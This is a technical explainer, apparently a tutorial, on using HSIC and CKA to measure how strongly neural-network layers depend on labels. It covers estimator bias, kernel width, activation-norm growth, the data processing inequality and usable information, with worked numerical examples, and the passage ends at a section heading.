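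The covariances between every feature of the activation and every feature of the label form a table, which may be infinite. Mathematicians call this table the cross-covariance operator. HSIC is the sum of the table's squared entries, which is called its squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm and explains the "Hilbert-Schmidt" in the name.

With finite data, the Gaussian kernel's width σ determines which dependences HSIC can detect. If σ is far too small, the kernel treats each activation as similar only to itself, and rearranging the labels doesn't change HSIC. If σ is very large, HSIC approaches the linear version divided by σ² and again depends only on the means. A common choice for σ is the median distance between data points. Ma and colleagues instead multiply σ² by the number of entries in the activation, because squared distances between random points grow in proportion to that number.

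### Significance and the unbiased estimator

The basic estimate can't fall below zero and chance pushes it above, so a positive estimate alone doesn't show that the layer and the label are related. In the example with activations 0, 1, 2, 3, there are six ways to choose which two inputs are positive. Linear HSIC is 4/9 for two of them, 1/9 for two and 0 for two, so the average is 0.19.

The permutation test uses exactly this comparison. It keeps the activations in place, shuffles the labels, recomputes HSIC and repeats this many times. The p-value is

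(1 + number of shuffles with HSIC at least as high as the real value) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With four inputs, one can check all six arrangements of the labels instead. Two of them reach 4/9, so the p-value is 1/3, and even perfect separation is only weak evidence of dependence. With ten inputs, five of them positive, there are 252 arrangements. Swapping the two labels leaves HSIC unchanged, so at least two arrangements share the highest value, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

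Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, derived the distribution of HSIC for independent variables and approximated it with a gamma distribution. In their experiments, this approximation performed identically to a test with 200 permutations and took about a hundredth of the computation. For probing, the permutation test is usually fast enough, since K stays the same for all shuffles. Pfister (2016), in *Joint Independence Testing*, proved that the permutation test holds its false-positive rate to the chosen level. This guarantee requires interchangeable cases, so if the dataset consists of matched pairs with opposite labels, one should shuffle labels only within each pair.

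The 2007 experiments also show that the test can find dependence that ordinary correlation misses. Gretton and colleagues mixed two independent variables by rotating them, which made them dependent but left them uncorrelated. They then appended up to three dimensions of noise to each variable. The HSIC tests generally did well for large rotations but were unreliable for small ones. Another test, which sorts the data into bins, never detected the dependence when each variable had four dimensions, even with 2,048 samples. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so binning them directly would not work.

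An unbiased estimator removes the upward push of chance from the estimate itself. The bias arises because the basic estimate reuses the same inputs within its averages, including comparisons of an input with itself. Gretton and colleagues give a version that averages only over distinct inputs. In an equivalent form, one sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and computes

HSIC (unbiased) = [A + B/((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2C/(m − 2)] / (m(m − 3))

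A is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L, B is the sum of all entries of K times the sum of all entries of L, and C is the sum of the products of their matching row totals. In the example, A = 12, B = 22 × 2 = 44 and C = 17, so the result is 7/12, or about 0.58. With labels 1, 0, 0, 1 on the same activations, it is −5/12. Negative values are normal for this estimator, and the results for the six arrangements of the labels sum to zero. The bias of the basic estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/m but grows with the spread of the activations, so it can differ between layers.

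### Two kinds of normalised HSIC

If every activation doubles, linear HSIC quadruples. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) removes this dependence on scale by dividing:

cosine form = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Normalised HSIC is usually called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It lies between 0 and 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, with each table read as one long vector. Researchers mostly use CKA to compare tables of activations from two networks, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the linear kernel as the near-universal choice for this. Replacing one of the activation tables with the label table gives a score for a layer and a label.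 If the activation is a single number and the label is 0/1, linear CKA is their squared correlation.

Ma and colleagues use a different normalisation. Writing K̄ and L̄ for the centred tables, they compute

ridge form = tr[ K̄(K̄ + εmI)⁻¹ × L̄(L̄ + εmI)⁻¹ ]

where ε is a small constant. Each centred table has principal directions, with an eigenvalue λ that measures how much variation lies along each. The formula replaces λ with λ/(λ + εm), which is close to 1 unless λ is small. Directions with a lot of variation and directions with moderate variation therefore count almost equally.

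The two forms can disagree completely. Suppose the activations 0, 1, 2, 3 gain a second entry with the values 10, −10, −10, 10, which is uncorrelated with both the label and the first entry. With linear kernels and ε = 0.01, the scores are:

| Activations | HSIC | Cosine form | Ridge form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| The same, multiplied by 10 | 44.4 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| The same as the first row, with the unrelated entry | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

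A linear probe could separate the two classes perfectly in all three rows. The cosine form drops sharply in the last row because it measures how much of the overall pattern of similarities the label accounts for, and the unrelated entry dominates that pattern.

The ridge form behaves more like a probe because it contains a kernel ridge regression, which is a penalised regression on the kernel's features. Multiplying the centred labels by K̄(K̄ + εmI)⁻¹ gives this regression's predictions on its own training data. For a binary label and a small ε, the ridge form is therefore roughly the share of the label's variance that the regression explains on that data. Like a probe's training score, it can come close to its maximum even for random labels if ε is very small. The maximum is one less than the number of label values, so it is 1 for a binary label and 9 for a label with ten values.

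Papers use the same name for different normalised forms of HSIC. Ma and colleagues use "nHSIC" for the ridge form, while *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (2025) uses it for the cosine form. A "normalised HSIC" of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without checking the formula.

### HSIC as a substitute for mutual information

HSIC entered deep learning largely through a theory called the information bottleneck. According to this theory, a good representation Z keeps information about the label Y and discards the rest of the input X, so it should minimise

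I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets the balance between the two aims. The first term causes trouble. A network without randomness computes Z exactly from X, and if the input is continuous, Z can fix it to arbitrarily many decimal places, which makes the mutual information infinite. The second term can't be infinite for a label with finitely many values, since it never exceeds the label's entropy. It is still hard to estimate, because one would need to know how activations are distributed in thousands of dimensions, and estimates from binned activations change with the size of the bins.

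One remedy is to add a little random noise to the activations before measuring, as Sakamoto and Sato (2025) do in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*. This makes the first term finite, but the result then depends on how much noise is added. Their upper bound on the information that Z holds about the input beyond the label quadruples when the standard deviation of the noise halves.

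Ma and colleagues replaced both mutual-information terms with the ridge form of normalised HSIC. The result, the HSIC bottleneck, is a way to train a network without backpropagation, the standard method of passing error signals back through all the layers. Each layer adjusts its own weights to lower

nHSIC(Z, X) − β nHSIC(Z, Y)

with β set to 500. Afterwards, a single output layer learns to turn the last activations into class predictions. With five residual blocks, a network trained this way reached 98.8% accuracy on handwritten digits, 88.3% on images of clothing and 59.4% on small colour photographs. The same architecture trained with backpropagation reached 98.4%, 87.6% and 56.5%. The paper itself describes the result on photographs as well below the state of the art, so the experiment shows that HSIC carries enough of a training signal to be useful, and little about whether the method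 is competitive. Combining three networks with kernel widths of 1, 5 and 10 worked better than using any one width, which suggests that normalisation doesn't remove the dependence on σ.

HSIC remains a popular substitute for mutual information. *ActQuant* (2026), on compressing models that control robots, recommends it because it doesn't require estimating a probability density. But HSIC isn't an estimator of mutual information, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established the exact relation between the two. In *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (2005), Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues proved that a related statistic, the kernel mutual information, is an upper bound on one particular estimate of mutual information, but only when the variables are nearly independent.

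The small examples above show that HSIC can differ even when mutual information is the same. Activations 0, 1, 2, 3 determine the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, and activations −1, 0, 0, 1 determine the labels 1, 0, 0, 1. Both sets of labels are balanced, so the mutual information is one bit in each case. With the same Gaussian kernel, HSIC is 0.129 in the first case and 0.039 in the second.

Some recent work on language models reports HSIC values under the name of mutual information. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activation at each step of its written reasoning with its activation for the correct answer. The values jumped at a few steps, often at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Their average was 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.20 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the ratio between them doesn't measure how much more information the second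 model held. The paper's theorems link mutual information to the rate of wrong answers, and they don't apply to HSIC values. Its evidence that the words matter is stronger because it comes from an intervention. Preventing the model from writing them hurt its performance considerably, while blocking the same number of random tokens had little effect.

### HSIC compared with a probe

Plain HSIC has no weights to fit, so it needs no optimiser or held-out test data. Its computation time grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is manageable for a few thousand. With a Gaussian kernel, it can detect nonlinear dependence, which a linear probe would miss and a more flexible probe would capture only with results that are harder to interpret. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) uses HSIC for this reason, detecting hallucinations from a weakened dependence between a language model's activations for its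 input and those for its output.

HSIC also works with labels that would be awkward for a classifier, because it needs only a measure of similarity between them. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* uses the positions of 12,774 particles in a simulated scene as the label. It compares these positions with a vision model's activations in batches of 128, using a Gaussian kernel for the positions and a linear kernel for the activations. Earlier, in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization*, Song, Smola and colleagues (2012) used HSIC to select the features of a dataset that depend most strongly on its labels. They found that several existing selection methods were special cases of theirs.

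HSIC doesn't predict the label of any individual input, so it has no accuracy, AUROC or false positive rate, and it can't serve as a monitor that flags a deceptive answer. A higher HSIC also doesn't guarantee that a probe would do better. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, compared image networks trained end to end with networks whose layers each learned separately. The middle layers of the end-to-end networks had higher normalised HSIC with the label, but their classes were harder to separate with a linear probe.

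## When can HSIC change although the signal does not?

HSIC depends on several things that don't affect how easily a linear probe reads a label, including the size of the activations, the number of directions in which they vary, the number of inputs and the settings of the kernel. Activations change in size and shape from layer to layer, so an HSIC curve can rise, fall or peak even if a probe would do equally well at every layer.

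### Activations grow with depth

Linear HSIC quadruples when every activation doubles, whereas a linear probe can halve its weights and make exactly the same predictions.

Activation norms (vector lengths) grow with depth in most transformers. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, write that norms often increase by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives mean norms for a 46-layer Gemma model of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the final layer. If the class means moved apart in the same proportion, linear HSIC would increase about 2,080-fold from layer 0 to the final layer with no gain in probe accuracy.

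*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports smaller increases in norm over five probed layers, by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Squaring these gives factors of about 10, 14 and 77 for linear HSIC. At each of the five layers, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama, so raw HSIC values aren't comparable between models either.

The growth comes from the residual stream, where each layer adds to a running vector. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the norm tends to increase when the additions point partly in the vector's existing direction. In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL. They favour the explanation that a layer can't easily erase old content,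 because it reads only a normalised copy of the vector, but can easily outweigh it by writing new content at a larger scale. However, they found that norms fell in some of EleutherAI's models.

Because of this normalisation, the next layer's computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). A larger activation is therefore not a stronger signal to the rest of the network.

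A simple remedy is to divide linear HSIC by the variance of the label and by the total variance of the activations (the sum of the variances of all entries). For a binary label, this gives the share of the total variance that lies between the two classes. In the earlier example with activations 0, 1, 2, 3 and labels 0, 0, 1, 1, the share is 0.44 / (0.33 × 1.67) = 0.80, and it stays at 0.80 if the activations double. One constant per layer is usually enough, since norms vary little within a layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that, in eight models, the standard deviation of the norms was at most 14.6% of their mean from the fourth layer on.

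If later layers add a lot of content unrelated to the label, the variance share falls, as does the cosine form. Raw HSIC stays flat, and a probe that can ignore the new directions does as well as before. A few extreme entries may be enough to cause the fall. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work on "massive activations" more than 3,000 times the mean, and an entry of that size can dominate the total variance if it varies between inputs.

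HSIC can also change when individual entries are rescaled. A neuron's output can be multiplied by a constant and the surrounding weights adjusted so that the network still computes the same function. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied such changes to three image classifiers and compared the activations before and after. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value scored the two versions as equivalent. An unpenalised linear probe is unaffected, because its weights can compensate for any invertible linear change. Standardising each entry before computing HSIC also removes the effect of this rescaling, but it gives entries that hardly vary the same weight as all others.

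### A Gaussian kernel can create a peak

With a Gaussian kernel of fixed width σ, growing activations first raise HSIC and then lower it, since the kernel is almost linear while σ is much larger than the distances between activations and treats only identical activations as similar once σ is much smaller. The same four activations show the effect at three scales:

| Activations | Linear kernel | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Gaussian, σ = median distance |
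|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.102 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.444 | 0.129 | 0.102 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 44.4 | 0.111 | 0.102 |

The value of 0.111 in the last row is a floor that does not depend on which two inputs are positive. For m inputs with a share p of positive cases, the floor is mp(1 − p)/(m − 1)², which is only 0.00025 for 1,000 balanced cases. HSIC can therefore fall much further in a realistic sample than in the table. If the typical distance between activations passes σ halfway through the network, HSIC can peak there even if a probe's accuracy is the same at every layer.

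Setting σ to each layer's median distance removes the effect of scale completely, because σ then grows with the activations. Ma and colleagues scale σ² with the number of entries, which gives every layer of the residual stream the same σ, because these layers all have the same width.

Directions unrelated to the label also influence the median distance. In the earlier example, adding an unrelated second entry (10, −10, −10, 10) to the activations 0, 1, 2, 3 raises the median distance from 1.5 to about 20 and lowers HSIC from 0.102 to 0.001, although the classes remain perfectly separable.

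### Small samples and the shape of the representation

The cosine form of normalised HSIC (CKA) can be high for unrelated data if the sample is small. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. The basic estimate rose steeply with the number of features, and it approaches 1 when both matrices have far more features than samples. The debiased version, which uses the unbiased estimator of HSIC, stayed at zero.

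Their comparison of image networks with brain recordings shows how this affects a depth profile. The basic estimate increased over the layers of two networks, both before and after they shuffled the brain data so that the recordings no longer matched the images. For magnetic recordings (MEG), the real and shuffled data gave the same curve. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the real fMRI scans, so nearly all of the original curve was unrelated to the images.

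The bias is much smaller for a single binary label than for two large matrices. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average linear CKA over all shufflings of the inputs:

chance level = √(PR of the activations × PR of the labels) / (m − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) measures the effective number of dimensions. It is the square of the sum of the centred table's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. If the variance is spread equally over 50 directions, PR is 50, and if one direction has nearly all of it, PR is close to 1. A binary label has a PR of exactly 1, and the PR of the activations can't exceed m − 1, where m is the number of inputs, so the chance level is at most 1/√(m − 1). This bound is 0.10 for 100 inputs and 0.03 for 1,000.

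The bias differs between layers because PR differs. With 1,000 inputs, the chance level of CKA is 0.002 at a layer with a PR of 4 and 0.02 at a layer with a PR of 400. If the representation spreads out this much with depth, CKA with a meaningless label rises tenfold.

PR still affects the signal itself after debiasing. With a linear kernel and a binary label, the basic estimate of CKA equals the variance share from above multiplied by √PR. A label that accounts for 1% of the variance has a CKA of 0.02 if PR is 4 and 0.20 if PR is 400, regardless of the number of inputs. The variance share has a chance level of 1/(m − 1) at every layer, so it is easier to compare across layers.

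Measuring only some of the entries lowers CKA. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, study recordings that cover a small part of a brain region. They show that the debiased estimator then underestimates the true CKA, and derive the approximate factor by which it does so. For one representation compared with a fully known binary label, their formula reduces to

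1 / √(1 + (PR − 1)/Q)

where Q is the number of sampled entries. With 1,000 sampled entries, the estimate is about 0.5% too low if PR is 10 and about 18% too low if PR is 500. For two identical populations with a PR of 300 and 200 sampled neurons each, their full formula gives 0.40 instead of 1.

Researchers who study language models normally have every entry of the activation, so this bias doesn't arise. It matters if they keep only a random subset of entries to save memory, as Alain and Bengio did, and is largest at the layers with the highest effective dimension. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and entries.

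### The ridge form can approach 1 for any labels

The ridge form of normalised HSIC can overfit and come close to 1 even for random labels. This follows in a few steps from the formula of Ma and colleagues.

Let u be the list of centred labels, scaled to length 1. For a binary label, the centred label table is mp(1 − p) times uuᵀ, so it has only one direction, u. Let the centred activation table have eigenvalues λᵢ with directions vᵢ. Substituting both into the formula gives

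ridge form = c × sum over i of (u·vᵢ)² × λᵢ/(λᵢ + εm)

with c = p(1 − p)/(p(1 − p) + ε), which is close to 1 when ε is small. The labels enter only through the weights (u·vᵢ)².

If the activation table has m − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, the directions vᵢ cover every pattern of centred labels, and the weights add up to 1. A linear kernel usually meets this condition when activations have at least m − 1 entries, and a Gaussian kernel meets it whenever all activations are different. As ε shrinks towards 0, every factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + εm) approaches 1, and so does the ridge form, whatever the labels are.

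The chance level for a given ε follows from the same expression. Averaged over all shufflings, each weight (u·vᵢ)² is 1/(m − 1), so

chance level = c × [sum over i of λᵢ/(λᵢ + εm)] / (m − 1)

The sum in brackets is the regression's effective number of parameters. Take 100 balanced cases and a Gaussian kernel so narrow that each activation resembles only itself. All 99 non-zero eigenvalues are then 1, and the ridge form has the same value for every possible labelling:

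| ε | Ridge form for any balanced labels |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The ridge form also depends on scale. With a linear kernel, doubling the activations quadruples the eigenvalues, which has the same effect on the activation term as dividing ε by four. Suppose an eigenvalue is one hundredth of εm at the first layer, so its direction gets 1% of its full weight. If the activations then grow as much as in the Gemma model, that direction gets 95% of its full weight at the last layer. The chance level therefore rises with depth even if only the norm changes.

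Rescaling each layer to the same total variance removes this effect but not the overfitting. One can choose the ε with which the kernel regression best predicts labels on held-out cases and report that held-out fit, but the result is then a nonlinear probe rather than a dependence statistic.

### In high dimension, the Gaussian kernel becomes almost linear

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, proved that a Gaussian kernel largely loses its ability to detect nonlinear dependence when both variables have very many dimensions. With σ set to the median distance, HSIC is then approximately a constant times the sum of the squared covariances between every entry of one variable and every entry of the other. That sum is linear HSIC, which misses any dependence for which those covariances are all zero.

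The reason is that distances become nearly equal. Write the squared distance between two activations as τ²(1 + L), where τ² is its average and L is the relative deviation from it. If L is small, the Gaussian kernel is approximately

exp(−τ²/2σ²) × (1 − τ²L/2σ²)

The squared distance between two activations equals the sum of their squared norms minus twice their dot product. Centring removes the norms, because each depends on only one activation, and leaves a multiple of the dot product, which is the linear kernel.

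Zhu and colleagues assume that the variance and second moment of every entry lie between fixed positive bounds, and that L shrinks fast enough as dimensions are added. L does so if the entries depend only weakly on one another. The number of inputs must also be fixed or grow more slowly than the number of dimensions.

A binary label has only one dimension, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, study the closer case of comparing two groups. They show that in high dimension the energy distance, a relative of HSIC, detects only differences in the groups' means and total variances. The expansion above leads to the same conclusion for HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and a binary label. For instance, if two entries have the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other, but the same means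 and variances in both classes, HSIC would hardly reflect the difference.

Even the differences in variance that HSIC detects may contribute very little to its value. Suppose an activation has 1,000 unrelated entries, each with a variance of 1, so that the median-based σ² is about 2,000. One further entry depends on the label. If its mean differs by 1 between the classes, it contributes about 2,700 times as much to HSIC as it would if it took the values −1 and 1 in one class and 0 in the other.

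Real activations probably meet the assumptions only in part. Massive activations make it unlikely that one upper bound holds for the second moments of all entries, and entries of the residual stream are often strongly correlated. The effective dimension, PR, matters more than the number of entries. If activations follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of L is √(2/PR), which is 0.45 for a PR of 10 and 0.045 for a PR of 1,000. The kernel is then close to linear at a layer with a PR of 1,000 but not at one with a PR of 10, so nonlinear dependence could seem to vanish with depth merely because the representation spreads over more dimensions. Researchers can check this by measuring how much the squared distances vary at each layer. Similar norms aren't sufficient evidence that the distances are similar, since a large offset shared by all activations also makes norms similar.

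Zhu and colleagues propose computing HSIC separately for each pair of entries and adding up the results. This detects nonlinear dependence on single entries but misses the dependence in the example with matching signs. Chakraborty and Zhang's method handles groups of entries and can detect that dependence if both entries are in the same group.

### How HSIC and probe accuracy disagree

Linear HSIC ignores the spread of cases around their class means, so it can rise while a probe gets worse. Suppose that activations at three layers are single numbers, that the label is balanced, and that each class follows a normal distribution:

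| Layer | Distance between means | Standard deviation within each class | Linear HSIC | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | almost 100% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 84% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 2.25 | 69% |

HSIC increases 3,600-fold from A to C, while accuracy falls by about 31 percentage points. The variance share ranks the layers correctly in this one-dimensional case, but it fails once activations have directions unrelated to the label, as shown above.

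Probe accuracy can also jump while HSIC stays the same. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the label (0 or 1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A probe on this entry alone is right 54% of the time. If a later layer adds a second entry containing only the noise, the probe can subtract it from the first and reach 100%. The second entry has the same mean in both classes, so linear HSIC stays at 0.0625, and a researcher who looked only at HSIC would miss the layer where the label became readable.

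With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC can also detect a dependence that a linear probe can't use, as in the earlier example of activations −1, 0, 0, 1 with labels 1, 0, 0, 1.

### Checks for an HSIC profile

Every HSIC profile needs a second curve, computed with shuffled labels at each layer. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a suitable procedure for comparing networks. They shuffle the inputs 200 times, apply each shuffle to all layers, and use roughly the 95th percentile of the scores as a threshold. If they report only the best match between layers, they also take the highest score within each shuffle. This matters because, in their simulations with unrelated random data, the highest CKA was greater for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

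For a whole profile, each layer should have its own threshold. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold for a maximum depends on the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer with the strongest signal. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum with this threshold turned an upward trend with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). Real and shuffled values of raw HSIC both grow with the square of the norm, so dividing by the shuffled average corrects for scale, but subtracting the shuffled curve does not.

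The debiased estimator avoids most of these complications. Its chance level is zero at every layer. Shi and colleagues show that the standard deviation of debiased CKA over shufflings of m inputs is √(2/(m(m − 3))), regardless of the effective dimension. With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.0014, so a difference of 0.001 between two layers means little. With 100 inputs, it is 0.014.

Finally, the curve should be computed with a linear kernel and with Gaussian kernels of several widths, for example half, one and two times each layer's median distance. A peak that moves or disappears when the width doubles depends on the scale at which the kernel compares activations and is poor evidence that the label is easiest to read at that layer.

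## How can a label become easier to read when no layer adds information?

A network computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer can't contain anything about the prompt that was missing from an earlier one. For a label that describes the prompt,

I(label; layer 20) ≤ I(label; layer 10) ≤ I(label; prompt)

where I is mutual information and "layer" means the activations at all token positions together. This is the data processing inequality. To see why it holds, imagine someone who sees both layers. They learn no more than from layer 10 alone, because they could have computed layer 20 themselves, and at least as much as from layer 20 alone.

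The mutual information between a layer and the label cannot rise with depth, but probe scores often rise over many layers. They can rise because later layers can rearrange the information into a form that a simple probe can read.

### Different prompts give different activations

The inequality allows information to be lost between layers, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different final-token activations at its last layer. This holds even though several parts of a transformer appear to discard information. Normalisation, for instance, gives a vector and its double almost the same result.

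In the proof, the squared distance between the activations of two prompts is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where a random draw from a continuous distribution lands with probability zero. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. For example, if the prompts differ at an early token, one attention head can copy that token's content to the final position. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, they also separate all pairs at once with probability one. A step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights that has volume onto a set that has none, so the result still holds after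 training.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, and a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network's activation function must also be analytic. GELU meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a kink at zero. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but not to training with gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common. Someone can also force a collision by choosing the weights by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

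Tests on real models support the theorem despite these gaps. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same final-token activation at any layer. The smallest distance between activations in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models either, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly at deep layers, so compressing saved activations this much can lose information.

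Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm needs the activations at every position of one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the activation there, then moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations.

The last layer's final-token activation identifies the prompt and is a function of all the activations at any earlier layer, so each full layer also identifies the prompt. If the prompt determines the label, the mutual information between the label and a full layer therefore equals the label's entropy at every depth, as Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies. This is also true of a network with random weights.

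Mutual information therefore doesn't show where a network makes a label easy to read. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of numbering all sentences and representing each by its number. These numbers would have the same mutual information with any label as the activations of a trained language model.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on who is reading. Let V be a set of allowed predictors, each of which turns an input into probabilities for the label. Define

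H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ p(correct label) that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X

H_V(Y) = the same when the predictors see no input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

I_V is the usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive V-information. V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that seeing X can never worsen the best prediction and I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, I_V is proportional to R², the share of variance explained. For linear probes, V is the set of all logistic regressions. The linear usable information about a balanced binary label is then one bit minus the lowest cross-entropy a logistic regression can reach.

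Some studies plot this quantity under another name. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) defines a layer's "decodable information" as the average reduction in a linear probe's cross-entropy relative to a null baseline.

Xu and colleagues use encryption to show that computation can create usable information. Suppose someone encrypts messages with RSA and the public key is known. With unlimited computing power, one could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with the topic of the message. But if V contains ordinary language-processing programs, the usable information about the topic is close to zero before decryption and much higher afterwards. A network's layers can likewise make a label easier to read, even though the data processing inequality means they cannot add mutual information with it.

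Another advantage is that usable information can be estimated from samples with a guarantee. With N cases, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

in natural units (one unit is 1.44 bits). B is a limit on how far the logarithms of the predicted probabilities can lie from zero. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the predictors in V can fit pure noise on N cases, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

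The guarantee is loose, since the second term alone is 0.24 bits with B = 3, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence. The guarantee also requires a limit on the probe's weights, because without one the probabilities can come arbitrarily close to zero and no finite B exists. Still, mutual information has no comparable guarantee in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues point out that one popular estimator can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

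### An exclusive-or example

A small example shows how one layer can raise linear usable information from nothing to the maximum. Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The label is 1 if their product is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the exclusive-or problem (with the label values swapped). Layer A stores the two inputs and leaves a third entry empty, and layer B writes the product into that entry:

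| Layer A | Layer B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) | 0 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) | 1 |

An MLP step needs only two hidden ReLU units to compute the product of x₁ and x₂ when each is ±1. The product equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, and the absolute value equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The step adds the product to the vector and changes nothing else, as in a residual stream.

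Both layers determine the label, so mutual information is one bit at each. At layer A, the mean activation is (0, 0, 0) for both label values. No logistic probe can beat a constant guess when the class means are equal, so linear usable information is zero. At layer B, a probe with weight c on the third entry and zero on the others has a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−c)) bits. The loss is 0.01 bits at c = 5 and approaches zero as c grows, so linear usable information is one bit.

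At layer A, a straight line can classify 75% of cases correctly by separating (1, 1) from the other three inputs. A logistic probe doesn't learn this line because it minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when every input gets a probability of one half.

The values of HSIC below assume a large sample in which the four inputs are equally common, with 0/1 labels and a linear kernel on the labels:

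| Measure | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear usable information (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| HSIC, linear kernel | 0 | 0.25 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.047 | 0.061 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel, σ = median distance | 0.010 | 0.025 |

Linear HSIC depends on the distance between the class means, so, like linear usable information, it is zero at layer A and positive at layer B. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is positive at both layers, because the kernel's features include products of entries. It still rises from layer A to layer B, by an amount that depends on the kernel's width. For a wide kernel, the value at layer B is about σ² times the value at layer A. The 1,000 unrelated entries in the earlier example raise the median-based σ² to about 2,000, so HSIC at layer A would be negligible compared with HSIC at layer B.

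The profile depends just as much on the choice of probe. A probe with two hidden ReLU units can compute the product, so its usable information is one bit at both layers and the profile is flat. A linear probe's score can therefore rise from one layer to the next even when the label was already present in the earlier layer, in a form that no weighted sum could recover.

### Single token positions

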